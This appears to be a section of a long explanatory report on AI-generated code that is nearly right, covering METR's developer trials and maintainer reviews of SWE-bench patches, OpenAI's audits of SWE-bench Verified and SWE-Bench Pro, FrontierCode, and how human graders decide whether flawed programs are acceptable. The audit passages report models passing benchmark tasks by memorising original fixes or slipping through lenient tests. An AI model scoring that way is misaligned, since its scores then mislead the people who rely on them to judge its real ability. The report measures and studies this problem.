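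Because the trial compared two whole ways of working, the extra time includes writing prompts, waiting for answers, and reading code that the developer later discarded. The result therefore does not show how much of the delay came from repairing nearly right code. It fits the row of the table where W is small, since people who know a project well can often write a change quickly, and generated code can then save them little time.

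The tools have changed a great deal since then. METR tried to measure the difference in a new experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools (METR, 2026). Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

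METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because more developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refuse probably gain the most from it, so the results from those who do take part are likely to understate the speedup. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects online posts that misread the new experiment as proof of an 18% boost. *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes METR as saying that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much more.

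So the 19% slowdown is a sound result about particular people and tools in early 2025, but a poor guide to what a developer would experience now. The gap between the developers' estimates and their measured times has held up better. They estimated that the tools had sped them up, when the tools had slowed them down.

### What developers complain about

Surveys reach far more people than experiments but record only what respondents report. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), developers ticked the problems they had encountered when using AI tools. Of the 31,476 who answered, 66% ticked "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code is more time-consuming. Only 20% ticked the next most common complaint about AI itself, a loss of confidence in their own problem-solving.

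These figures show that nearly right code is a familiar annoyance, but they don't measure how often it happens or how much time it takes. A developer who met one such answer all year counts the same as one who meets them every day. Nearly a quarter of respondents ticked that they did not use AI tools regularly, which probably lowers the other percentages. Our World in Data points out that the respondents are not a random sample, because people who often use Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey.

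In the same survey, about 70% of those who rated the effects of AI agents agreed that agents had reduced the time they spent on specific development tasks. Repairing generated code can be irritating and still take less time than writing it from scratch. But the METR trial is a reason to treat reported savings with some caution.

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents chose a statement saying they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Only 6.6% said they trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. Stack Overflow compares the 87% who now have some level of trust with 31% the year before. However, the 2025 question asked how far people trusted the accuracy of AI output, without mentioning whether they could check it, so much of the jump may come from the new wording. The headline results include no new figure for almost-right answers.

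Developers' use of AI follows a similar pattern. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67% used it to generate code in areas they knew and 61% to debug, but only 20% used it to deploy, run or troubleshoot production systems, which customers depend on. Familiar code is easier to check, and a missed fault in a production system is expensive. About 75% of respondents rated AI useful or very useful for implementation work, according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026).

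Reported time savings can fall even as tools improve. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) covers the latest yearly survey by Atlassian, which makes software for development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year. This could reflect smaller savings, more realistic estimates or a different set of respondents. Engineering leaders also reported spending more time than developers did on managing and correcting AI output, which suggests that some of the repair work falls to people who did not ask for the code.

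### Who gains, and from which faults

Near-correct code helps most when the user would take a long time to write the program but can check it quickly. Unfamiliarity with a language slows the writing, but it also tends to make the checking worse. The IBM experiment shows both effects. Two engineers with rusty Python gave up on translating alone, after 13 and 17 minutes. With AI help, both made good progress and improved on the translations they received, one by reading the code closely and the other by writing tests from the start. Among all 32 participants, though, engineers who had used Python in the past month had about 15 times the odds of improving on the AI's code, compared with those who had used it only within the past year. The size of that ratio is very uncertain with so few participants, but the direction is plausible.

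Nearly right code is riskier for beginners. Dakhel and colleagues, who compared Copilot's programs with students' work, suggest that Copilot suits experienced programmers who can judge its output, while novices may trust it and miss its flaws. Beginners would be slow to write the program themselves, so Copilot appears to save them the most time, but they are also the least able to check whether that saving is real.

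Knowing in advance what the code should look like also helps. Barke and colleagues distinguish programmers who have a plan and use Copilot to carry it out faster from those who are unsure how to proceed and use it to explore. Someone with a plan can compare the suggestion with what they were about to write. Barke and colleagues advise against showing such users long, low-confidence suggestions. Someone who is exploring may welcome several options, but then has more to read and compare.

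Faults that stop the program at once, like the missing `abs()` in the odd-and-even program, do the least harm because running the code brings q close to zero. The harm from a fault that raises no error, like the one in the anagram program, depends largely on what the code is for. If a script renames a folder of photographs once, the user will see the wrong names and can run it again. If a function decides who may open a file, a stranger might notice the fault before the user does.

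## Why do reviewers turn down code that passes its tests?

On a shared project, generated code has to satisfy a maintainer, who probably did not ask for it and will have to maintain it. Maintainers turn down working code because it is hard to read, inconsistent with the rest of the project or likely to cause problems later. They also turn down code when they notice a fault that the tests missed.

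The best evidence on how often reviewers reject code that passes its tests comes from a study METR published in March 2026. METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written pull requests that passed a well-known benchmark's tests, even after accounting for the good code that maintainers sometimes reject.

### METR's study of maintainers

The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from SWE-bench. OpenAI selected them in 2024 after expert engineers checked 1,699 problems for unfair tests and unclear descriptions.

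METR recruited four active maintainers by email. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing framework). These three projects account for 95 of the 500 problems. Together the maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, for an hourly wage and a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly.

The patches (sets of changed lines) came from earlier runs by the research group Epoch AI with five models: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models were released between mid-2024 and September 2025.

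The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in a private copy of each project as it stood before the original fix. METR told them that people had written some of the patches, but not who or what had written each one. For each patch, a maintainer decided whether to merge it or request changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had got towards being mergeable, from 0 to 100%.

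METR asked the maintainers to review the patches as they normally would, with two exceptions. The old copies could not run the projects' automated checks, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also told them to ignore whether a patch included its own tests, because nobody had prompted the models to write proper ones.

In the main analysis, the maintainers judged only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted the rest as rejected, assuming that a maintainer would not merge a patch that failed them.

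### What the maintainers objected to

A maintainer could reject a patch because it did not solve the problem or had bugs ("core functionality"), because it broke code elsewhere in the project ("breaks other code"), or because it was long-winded, ignored the project's conventions or was otherwise poorly written ("code quality").

Only the code-quality rejections concern code that works. A patch with a core functionality fault doesn't work correctly, and it passed because the tests missed the fault. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to such faults, so better tests would fail some of the patches that maintainers now reject.

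Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches varied by model. They accepted far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also found more core functionality faults in patches that had passed the tests. With Claude Opus 4, passing patches rose from 51 to 60, but the share that maintainers would merge hardly changed. Much of the model's progress came from turning failures into code that worked but was badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 had 61 passing patches to Claude Sonnet 4.5's 63, but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models.

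A later example shows how working code can fail a review. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In one task, the model must send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`, which adds the prefix "warning:" and prints the message to standard error, the channel for error messages. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to standard error.

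The user sees the same text either way. But if somebody later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of each warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen. The task's criteria make this a reason to reject the patch. A test that compares the program's current output with the expected output can't detect the problem, and a maintainer who spots it could fix it in a few minutes.

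### Reviewers who reject good code

To find out how often maintainers turn down acceptable code, METR mixed in 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. Some of the rejections are probably noise, since two maintainers can disagree about whether a patch is good enough to merge. Others may reflect standards that have changed since the original merge.

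METR therefore divides every merge rate by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/0.68, or 50%.

The division is valid if maintainers accept 68% of the patches that deserve merging and none of the others. If a share *g* of a model's patches deserves merging, maintainers then accept 0.68*g* of all its patches, and dividing by 0.68 gives back *g*. If they also accept some bad patches, the adjusted score is too high.

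On average across the five models, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would merge, or 24.2 points higher after the adjustment. The approximate averages in the table are calculated from these gaps, which METR publishes.

| | AI patches | Human patches | AI patches, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests | 58% | 100% | 58% |
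| Maintainer would merge | 23% | 68% | 33% |
| At least 80% of the way to mergeable | 34% | 85% | 40% |

So maintainers accepted about 39% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, or 58% after the adjustment.

Every adjusted score depends on an acceptance rate measured on only 47 patches. With so small a sample, the true rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 80%, which would put the adjusted gap between roughly 16 and 29 points. METR's published margins of error leave out this uncertainty, but even a 16-point gap would be large.

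METR also expresses the difference as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about 50 minutes if success means passing the tests and about 8 minutes if it means the maintainers' approval. The exact figures are uncertain because the benchmark's problems don't vary much in length, but METR considers the large difference between them reliable.

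### How close did the rejected patches come?

A rejection may mean little if the maintainer only wants a variable renamed. METR checked for this by replacing the merge decision with a looser criterion, which counts a patch as successful if the maintainer rates it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. The last row of the table shows the results under this criterion.

METR describes the results under the easier criterion as very similar. The raw gap shrinks from 34.9 points to 23.8 because some of the rejected patches were nearly acceptable. But the human patches also do better under this criterion, so METR divides the models' scores by 0.85 instead of 0.68. Calculated from the table, the adjusted gap falls only from 24 points to about 18.

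In the raw figures, about 58 of every 100 AI patches passed the tests and maintainers would merge 23 of those, leaving 35 that passed but were turned down. If every merged patch also reached the 80% mark, about 11 of those 35 were near misses. Maintainers therefore thought most of the rejected patches needed more than minor edits, though they estimated this without making the repairs.

### Is the gap growing?

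Test scores rose an estimated 9.6 percentage points a year faster than adjusted merge rates. METR calls this weak evidence. The standard error is 5.5 points, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level, and the estimate depends heavily on the choice of models and projects. It falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only models that led the field at release are included. On scikit-learn alone, merge rates appear to have risen faster than test scores.

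Trends fitted to METR's data for the whole period show language models improving at programming, although *Are LLMs not getting better?*, an essay based on the same data, concludes that they made no progress for over a year. METR's figures for the difference in yearly growth, before and after the adjustment, together imply that adjusted merge rates rose by about 18 points a year, compared with 28 for test scores. Much of the rise may have come with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, which leaves only three later models for judging progress over the rest of that year. A comment on the essay also points out that the five models were not always their makers' flagships.

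Joel Becker, one of the study's four researchers, does not think the finding settles how useful AI agents are either. According to The Decoder, he expects even a twofold to tenfold shortfall to close quickly if capabilities keep doubling every three to six months.

### How realistic was the review?

Each model had one attempt and, unlike most human contributors, could not revise its work after a review. Many of the rejected patches might have been accepted on a second attempt. METR says it is not claiming a limit on what the models can do, and that better prompting would probably fix many of the quality problems. The lack of automated checks may also have led to more rejections, since such checks often catch formatting errors before a person looks at the code.

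The instruction to ignore missing tests helped them, because maintainers normally expect a fix to come with a test.

All the human patches are in the project's public history, so maintainers may have accepted some because they recognised them. If so, 68% is too high an estimate of how often maintainers accept good code, and the adjusted scores are too low.

The adjusted gap also varied by project, at 18 points on scikit-learn, 23 on Sphinx and 43 on pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so these data can't show whether their gaps reflect the project's standards or the reviewer's. METR checked whether maintainers became harsher or more lenient as they saw further attempts at the same issue, and found no sign of either.

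### How long would the repairs take?

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) gives a rough idea from a smaller comparison. METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis, and METR's own staff reviewed the code. The issues had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average.

The model passed all the human-written tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 points. After excluding runs in which the model had found the human solution on GitHub, the staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and found that none was ready to merge.

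Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and two had other quality problems. One did not implement the main function correctly. The other 11 all failed on the main function, but had most of the other faults at similar rates. In this very small sample, passing the tests did not indicate that the model had done the rest of the work.

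METR's staff estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of the four passing pull requests mergeable, and at least 15 minutes for any of them. The average for all 15 pull requests was 42 minutes. METR notes that each fault might be easy to fix, for instance by telling the model that it forgot the documentation. But every pull request had at least three kinds of fault, and nine of the 15 had at least four.

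Under the model from the previous section, if a program would take 78 minutes to write and the generated version takes 26 minutes to repair, the generated code saves time as long as the user spends less than 52 minutes on prompting, reading and checking. Few people would call a 26-minute repair a minor edit, though, and the true figure may be higher, because the staff made their estimates with the human solution in front of them and did not carry out the repairs. METR calls the estimates very rough.

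The two studies can't be compared directly. The human solutions changed over 500 lines on average in the 2025 study, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. The 2025 study also counted missing tests as a fault, but all 15 pull requests would have been turned down even without that criterion, because each had at least two other kinds of fault.

### Tests that are too strict

A benchmark can also fail code that a maintainer would have been happy with. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the problems.

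In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not mention, like the function name `get_annotation` in the example given earlier. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not ask for. One of these problems concerns `nthroot_mod`, a function in the symbolic mathematics library SymPy that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a modulo p. The original pull request fixed three separate issues with the function. The description mentions only one of them, a missing solution at x = 0, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the missing solution but failed on the other two issues.

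The 59.4% applies to problems that a strong model had trouble with, where bad tests are to be expected. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark if the 362 problems outside that group are all sound. Epoch AI had estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were flawed.

METR's estimate is much lower still, but it measures something different from OpenAI's. METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. They were judging whether a particular failing patch was good enough to merge, while OpenAI's reviewers were judging whether a problem's tests could fail a correct solution. A patch that fails an unfair test can still be wrong or badly written. METR's sample also came from three projects, which did not include SymPy or pylint, the source of the `get_annotation`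 case.

METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, and one case in 27 (3.7%) is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. METR counted every failing patch as a rejection, so the adjusted gap between tests and maintainers shrinks if maintainers would have merged some of those patches. It falls from 24 points to about 22 if they would have merged 3.7% of them, and to about 12 if they would have merged 19%. Over-strict tests could therefore account for a good part of the gap at worst, but probably not all of it.

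Strict tests can also favor models that have memorized the original pull request, because those models are more likely to produce a name that the description doesn't state. OpenAI found that every frontier model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for some of the problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned the Django version that introduced it.

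OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Later in 2026, it audited SWE-Bench Pro too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these more closely, and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, labelled 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

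Some of those tasks instead had tests that were too lenient. This was the problem the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory.

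### Newer models

METR's study covers models only up to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nobody appears to have repeated it with models from late 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, which turns maintainers' standards into written criteria. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, and Lu and colleagues report that each task took over 40 hours.

Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that fails any of them. Such a patch scores zero. Other patches get a weighted score for the criteria they meet, including some, such as style and readability, that would not necessarily prevent a merge.

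FrontierCode guards against tests that are too lenient or too strict. Each task's developer tries to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted, and also writes an unusual but valid one to see whether the criteria reject it. If a model's function has a different name from the one in the tests, a language model can adapt the tests to match. The benchmark also runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail if they capture the problem.

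In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Cognition released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), on October 27. Claude Opus 5.5 leads on it with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The new criteria put more weight on requirements that a careful programmer would infer without being told. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the model should fix both.

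These scores can't be compared directly with METR's merge rates, because they are average marks rather than shares of patches that a maintainer would accept, and Cognition does not divide them by a score for human patches. A human score would be useful because merged human code often has faults too. In 80% of the new tasks, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project originally merged, and Cognition's checks often found unusual cases that the original code did not handle properly. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure these tools.

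### Reviews on live projects

Maintainers' accounts from late 2026 suggest that the objections have mostly changed rather than disappeared. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to his terminal emulator library involve AI. He says AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong or superficial to roughly right over the past year.

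Lamb (2026) helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a database engine. In *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, he writes that he still sees a lot of AI code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, solves a problem that nobody has, or treats a symptom instead of the cause. SWE-bench largely avoids these faults because its tasks start from issues that a project has already chosen to fix.

DataFusion also had about 500 open pull requests by mid-October, up from 300 in the summer. One account opened twelve in under three hours. Lamb used to give every contributor a careful review because opening a pull request took real effort. He no longer does, because writing one now often takes less effort than reviewing it.

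Maintainers reject some pull requests for reasons that have little to do with the code. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) examines pull requests that maintainers had marked as low-quality AI output. The recorded reasons include failed builds and incorrect fixes, but also breaches of a project's AI policy and looking AI-generated. In most cases the maintainer closed the pull request without comment or review.

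Many reviewers say they hold AI code to a stricter standard. Roy (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. If they still had doubts after a review, 19.4% would block a pull request written by a person, but 43.9% would block one written by AI. They have some reason for caution, since Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that merged pull requests from agents had 1.62 times the odds of needing a later fix. METR's maintainers did not know which patches came from AI. If reviewers act as they told Roy they would, some of the patches those maintainers accepted would be rejected on a live project, where the reviewer knows that a model wrote them.

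## How does a grader decide that a slightly wrong program is acceptable?

A grader who accepts a faulty program has read the requirement, looked for faults, estimated the edit that would fix them, weighed the harm a missed fault could do, and compared the result with some threshold, whether or not they were aware of each step. Two careful graders can disagree at any of these steps.

In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and colleagues give an example small enough to follow all the way through. The task is to remove the None values from a dictionary called `d`. A Python dictionary stores values under labels called keys, and None is the value programmers use to mean "nothing here". A model might write:

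`dict((k,v) for k,v in d.items() if v)`

This line copies each key and value into a new dictionary if the value passes the condition `if v`. None fails the condition, as it should, but so do 0, False and empty strings, because Python treats all of them as false. Given {'a': 0, 'b': None, 'c': 3}, the program returns {'c': 3} instead of {'a': 0, 'c': 3}.

Replacing `if v` with `if v is not None` fixes the program. The repair adds only 12 characters, but the fault is easy to miss because the program runs without an error and returns a well-formed dictionary. Evtikhiev and colleagues compare this program with `list(d.values())`, which returns all the values, including None, and drops the keys. Both programs fail the task, but the `if v` version is much closer to a solution.

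### From the request to the verdict

The request is somewhat ambiguous. Taken literally, it covers only None, but someone cleaning up a contact list might use "None values" loosely for anything blank and would be glad to have the empty text removed too. Another grader might object that the program builds a new dictionary and leaves `d` unchanged. If the user expected `d` to hold the result, even the repaired line needs `d =` in front of it.

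Larger tasks leave more room for interpretation. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, three models wrote programs that compare the DNA of different species. The prompt asked for a score "for each pair of species", and some programs also compared a species with itself. The researchers counted this as a logical mistake but acknowledged that the wording made the intention hard to work out.

Next, the grader looks for faults by reading the code, running it or comparing it with a known solution. The IBM engineers in *Perfection Not Required?* said they would review and test generated code as they would a colleague's. One would be content if five or six test cases gave the right output. The dictionary program passes every test case that doesn't contain a zero, a False or an empty value. Two of the engineers found a logic error in a translated line because the tool also showed them alternative translations.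 A grader who finds no fault accepts the program as correct.

A grader who does find the fault has to judge the size of the repair. It adds only twelve characters to a single line and takes a few seconds to type, but it makes the original 37-character line about a third longer. A version with `if v is None` is only four characters away from the correct line, yet it keeps exactly the values that the user wanted to remove. It is less dangerous than the first version, though, because anyone who looks at the output will see that it is wrong.

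Developers who edit generated code often change its logic. Liang and colleagues sorted recorded edits to generated code and found that 56% changed what the code did, 14% improved its quality, 10% adapted it without much change to its function, and 9% removed it. The 56% includes new features as well as repairs, so it doesn't show how often developers were fixing a mistake.

The harm from the missing zero depends on the data. Suppose the dictionary holds survey answers about how many children people have, with None for people who did not answer. In the example above, the two people who answered have 0 and 3 children, an average of 1.5. The faulty program drops the person with no children, so the average becomes 3, which looks plausible.

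Finally, the grader needs a threshold. One of the IBM engineers would rather do the work himself if the code was "egregiously wrong", but would otherwise take any head start he could get. Another guessed that some people would be satisfied with a tool that was 10% effective, while others would never be satisfied. A third said small faults unrelated to the main problem become annoying if they keep interrupting the work. By that standard, a grader could accept the dictionary program at first but lose patience if the same fault kept recurring.

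### Miah and Zhu's method

An evaluation can leave the whole judgement to the person using the tool. Miah and Zhu (2024) set out to do this in *User-Centric Evaluation of ChatGPT Capability of Generating R Program Code*. They collected 351 exercises from six textbooks on R, a programming language for statistics. They kept each book's answer as the reference solution, labelled the exercises by difficulty and type, and then drew five random sets of 20.

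One tester, a master's student in data analytics who had never used ChatGPT, worked through all 100 exercises. For each one, the student wrote a request and checked the answer. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the student revised the request to address what had gone wrong and tried again. The student aimed to use as few attempts as possible, with a limit of ten per exercise.

The study's main metric is the average number of attempts per task, written #attempt_k, where k is the limit on attempts. Miah and Zhu propose it as a replacement for pass@k, which does not allow for revised requests.

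The student also scored each final answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, with a written description for every score.

| Quality | What the student judged | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Does the code give the same output as the textbook's answer? | 4.42 |
| Completeness | Does it cover everything in the exercise? | 4.88 |
| Structuredness | Is the code well organized? | 4.80 |
| Conciseness | Is it free of needless lines, compared with the textbook's answer? | 3.80 |
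| Logic clarity | Do the steps follow a clear order? | 4.79 |
| Parameter coverage | Does it use the names and values given in the exercise? | 4.84 |
| Readability | Are the code and its explanation easy to understand? | 4.82 |
| Depth of explanation | Does the accompanying text explain the code well? | 4.86 |

*Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024), a review from the same group, explains the choice of qualities. Users have to check the code before they rely on it, so it should be well structured and have clear logic. They may also have to revise it, which is easier if the code is concise, complete and close to correct.

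Under the guideline, the student was to count code as satisfactory if it was correct when compared with the reference solution, or close enough to it. Miah and Zhu state that a program that does not work can therefore be satisfactory if a minor edit would fix it.

### What the student accepted

The student was satisfied with the first answer for 72 of the 100 exercises. Another 14 took two attempts and six took three. One exercise was still unsolved after ten. The mean number of attempts was 1.61 overall, 1.16 for easy exercises, 1.71 for medium ones and 2.19 for hard ones.

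This mean includes the failed exercise, counted as ten attempts. Miah and Zhu's averages for each difficulty level fit a sample of 37 easy, 42 medium and 21 hard exercises, which took 43, 72 and 46 attempts respectively. That makes 161 attempts on 100 exercises, or exactly 1.61 each, so no exercise is missing. The 92 exercises that needed three attempts or fewer account for 118 of the 161. If the failure accounts for ten, the other seven exercises took 33 attempts, or nearly five each. Without the failure, the mean would be 151/99, or about 1.53.

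The accuracy scores suggest that the student accepted some faulty programs. At least a quarter of the final answers scored 4 or lower, and a 4 means "mostly accurate with minor errors". At least two accepted answers must have scored 3 or lower, and the description of a 3 includes the words "incorrect with errors". The mean over 100 answers was 4.42, so they lost 58 points in total. The median was 5, so at most 49 answers lost any points. If each of those had lost only one point, the total would be at most 49, and the failed exercise alone cannot account for the difference.

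Exercises that asked for a chart had the most doubtful answers. About a quarter of these answers scored 3 or lower for accuracy, though the student had accepted nearly all of them. A chart can differ from the textbook's version and still be useful, so some of the low scores may reflect differences that a user would not mind.

Miah and Zhu do not report how many of the accepted programs worked without an edit, so the student's 99 successes out of 100 can't be compared with the share of programs that pass a set of tests.

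Neither the scores nor the student's number of attempts improved noticeably between the first set of exercises and the last, even after an adjustment for difficulty. Miah and Zhu conclude that people don't learn to use ChatGPT well just by using it. But the results could have been the same if the student had become better at writing requests and also stricter about the answers.

### What the attempt count leaves out

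The mean number of attempts per task can hide failures when attempts are limited. Suppose model A solves 90 out of 100 tasks on the first attempt and never solves the other ten, while model B solves ten on the first attempt and 90 on the second. With a limit of ten attempts per task, both models use 190 attempts, a mean of 1.9 per task. If the limit were 20, A's mean would rise to 2.9 and B's would stay at 1.9.

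*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) avoids this by reporting two figures. The first is the share of problems solved within k attempts. For k = 10, this is 90% for A and 100% for B. The second is the median number of attempts, counting an unsolved problem as k + 1 to distinguish it from one solved on the last attempt. The median is 1 for A and 2 for B. Together, the figures show that A is usually quicker and B is more dependable. In the ChatGPT study, the two figures would be 99% and 1.

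In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, however, the tests on LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, decide whether an answer is correct. Miah and Zhu's count of attempts depends on the tester's standards as well as on the model. If a stricter student had rejected ten of the 72 answers that passed at the first attempt, and each had then needed one more try, ChatGPT's mean would have been 1.71 instead of 1.61, with the same first answers.

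The attempt count offers little support for the student's other judgements, because the same student decided when to stop. A lenient verdict would both raise the scores and lower the count. Miah and Zhu nevertheless describe attempts and completion time as objective measures, and argue that the student's scores should be trustworthy because they are consistent with these measures.

The completion times are also doubtful. They average 47 seconds, and the shortest for a hard exercise is one second. Nobody can write a request and check the answer in one second, so either that record is wrong or the timing did not cover the whole task.

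### How close is close enough?

Miah and Zhu's description of their procedure does not quite match their guideline. They write that the student tried again if an answer was unsatisfactory "in terms of the correctness of the generated code". A student who followed this rule and noticed the missing zero in the dictionary program would ask for another version, even though the program is acceptable under the guideline because 12 more characters would fix it. The accuracy scores suggest that the student followed the guideline at least some of the time, but they do not show how consistently.

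The guideline also doesn't distinguish closeness to the reference solution from closeness to a working program. If a model solves the dictionary task with a four-line loop and again omits `is not None` from the condition, its code looks nothing like a one-line reference solution but needs the same 12-character repair. A student who compares the loop with the reference might reject it, even though a student who considers the edit would accept it.

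Neither version sets a limit on how many characters or minutes a minor edit may take. Miah and Zhu also do not say whether the person making the edit is a beginner or an expert, or whether a silent fault should count for more than an obvious one. They acknowledge that a more rigorous criterion is desirable but difficult to define.

They also concede that real users do not usually have a reference solution, so a tester's verdict may differ from a user's. Both may be satisfied with the dictionary program after one attempt, but for different reasons. A tester who compares it with the correct line sees the difference and accepts it as a near miss, whereas a user who has only the program may accept it because they think it is correct.

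The choice of exercises also makes the judgement easier. Textbook questions are clearly worded and come with checked answers, so the tester has much less interpreting to do. Miah and Zhu note that such questions may not represent what people actually ask for. They also say the hand-made labels may contain errors, and the one exercise they print in full seems to be mislabelled. It is labelled "hard", which they define as more than ten lines of code, but the textbook's answer has five.

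The study had only one tester, so we can't tell how much the results depend on that person. It is best read as a careful record of what one student was willing to accept from an early version of ChatGPT.

### Later work by the same group

The group's later papers mostly rely on measures that need no human grader. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* still maintains that code need not be correct if it is good enough to use, but concedes that the attempt count depends heavily on subjective judgement and so is hard to apply at scale.

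Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2024) built *ScenEval*, a larger benchmark for Java, from textbooks, a tutorial website and the programming forum Stack Overflow. They kept the R study's labels for difficulty and topic but went back to using tests to judge correctness. A tool generated the test cases from both ChatGPT's code and the reference solution. A near-correct program fails if any of these cases exposes its fault.

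A year later, Ghosh Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, returned to the idea of code as a starting point. They call manual evaluation valuable but laborious and error-prone, and count code smells instead. A code smell is a feature, such as duplicated code, that often causes trouble when someone changes the program later. Code from four models had on average 63% more smells than the human-written reference solutions.

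A count of code smells gives some indication of how pleasant code will be to work with, but little of whether a given fault is acceptable. The dictionary line is as short and tidy with `if v` as with `if v is not None`, so the count would probably not distinguish the two versions.

Ghosh Paul and colleagues also misreport the results of the 2024 study. They give ChatGPT's score as 3.8 out of 5, but that was its mean for conciseness, the lowest of the eight qualities. The average across all eight was about 4.65. They also give its average time as 42 seconds, when it was 47.

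### A rule for repairs

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Code* has a more explicit rule about which faults to forgive. The researchers wanted to test whole programs, but seven of the nine the models wrote would not run. They thought it unrealistic to reject a large program over a missing import or a misspelled name, since a programmer would just fix it. Unlike Miah and Zhu's student, they chose not to ask the models again, because each model would then have received different prompts.

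A developer repaired the errors that stopped each program from running. The developer fixed errors in a program's logic only if the error message made the mistake easy to work out, and left anything that required a deeper understanding of the code. The seven programs had between one and five errors each. One that needed four repairs then passed five of the seven tests, more than either of the two programs that had run without repairs.

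The dictionary program would get no repair under this rule, because it produces no error message. The line in the paper by Evtikhiev and colleagues does have an extra closing bracket, which would stop Python from running it. The developer would remove the bracket but leave `if v` alone, and the program would then fail any test that included a zero.

This makes the verdict easier to reproduce, because two developers who see the same error message will often make the same repair. It also favors faults that users are likely to notice themselves. However, it does not measure the size of the edit, so a grader would repair five obvious errors in one program but leave one silent error in another unrepaired.

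### Other questions to ask a grader

Evtikhiev and colleagues graded helpfulness on a scale from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the program is irrelevant to the problem, and 1 means it contains something relevant, "but it is easier to write the solution from scratch". A score of 2 means it needs significant changes "compared to the size of the snippet", 3 means it "needs to be slightly changed", and 4 means it solves the problem.

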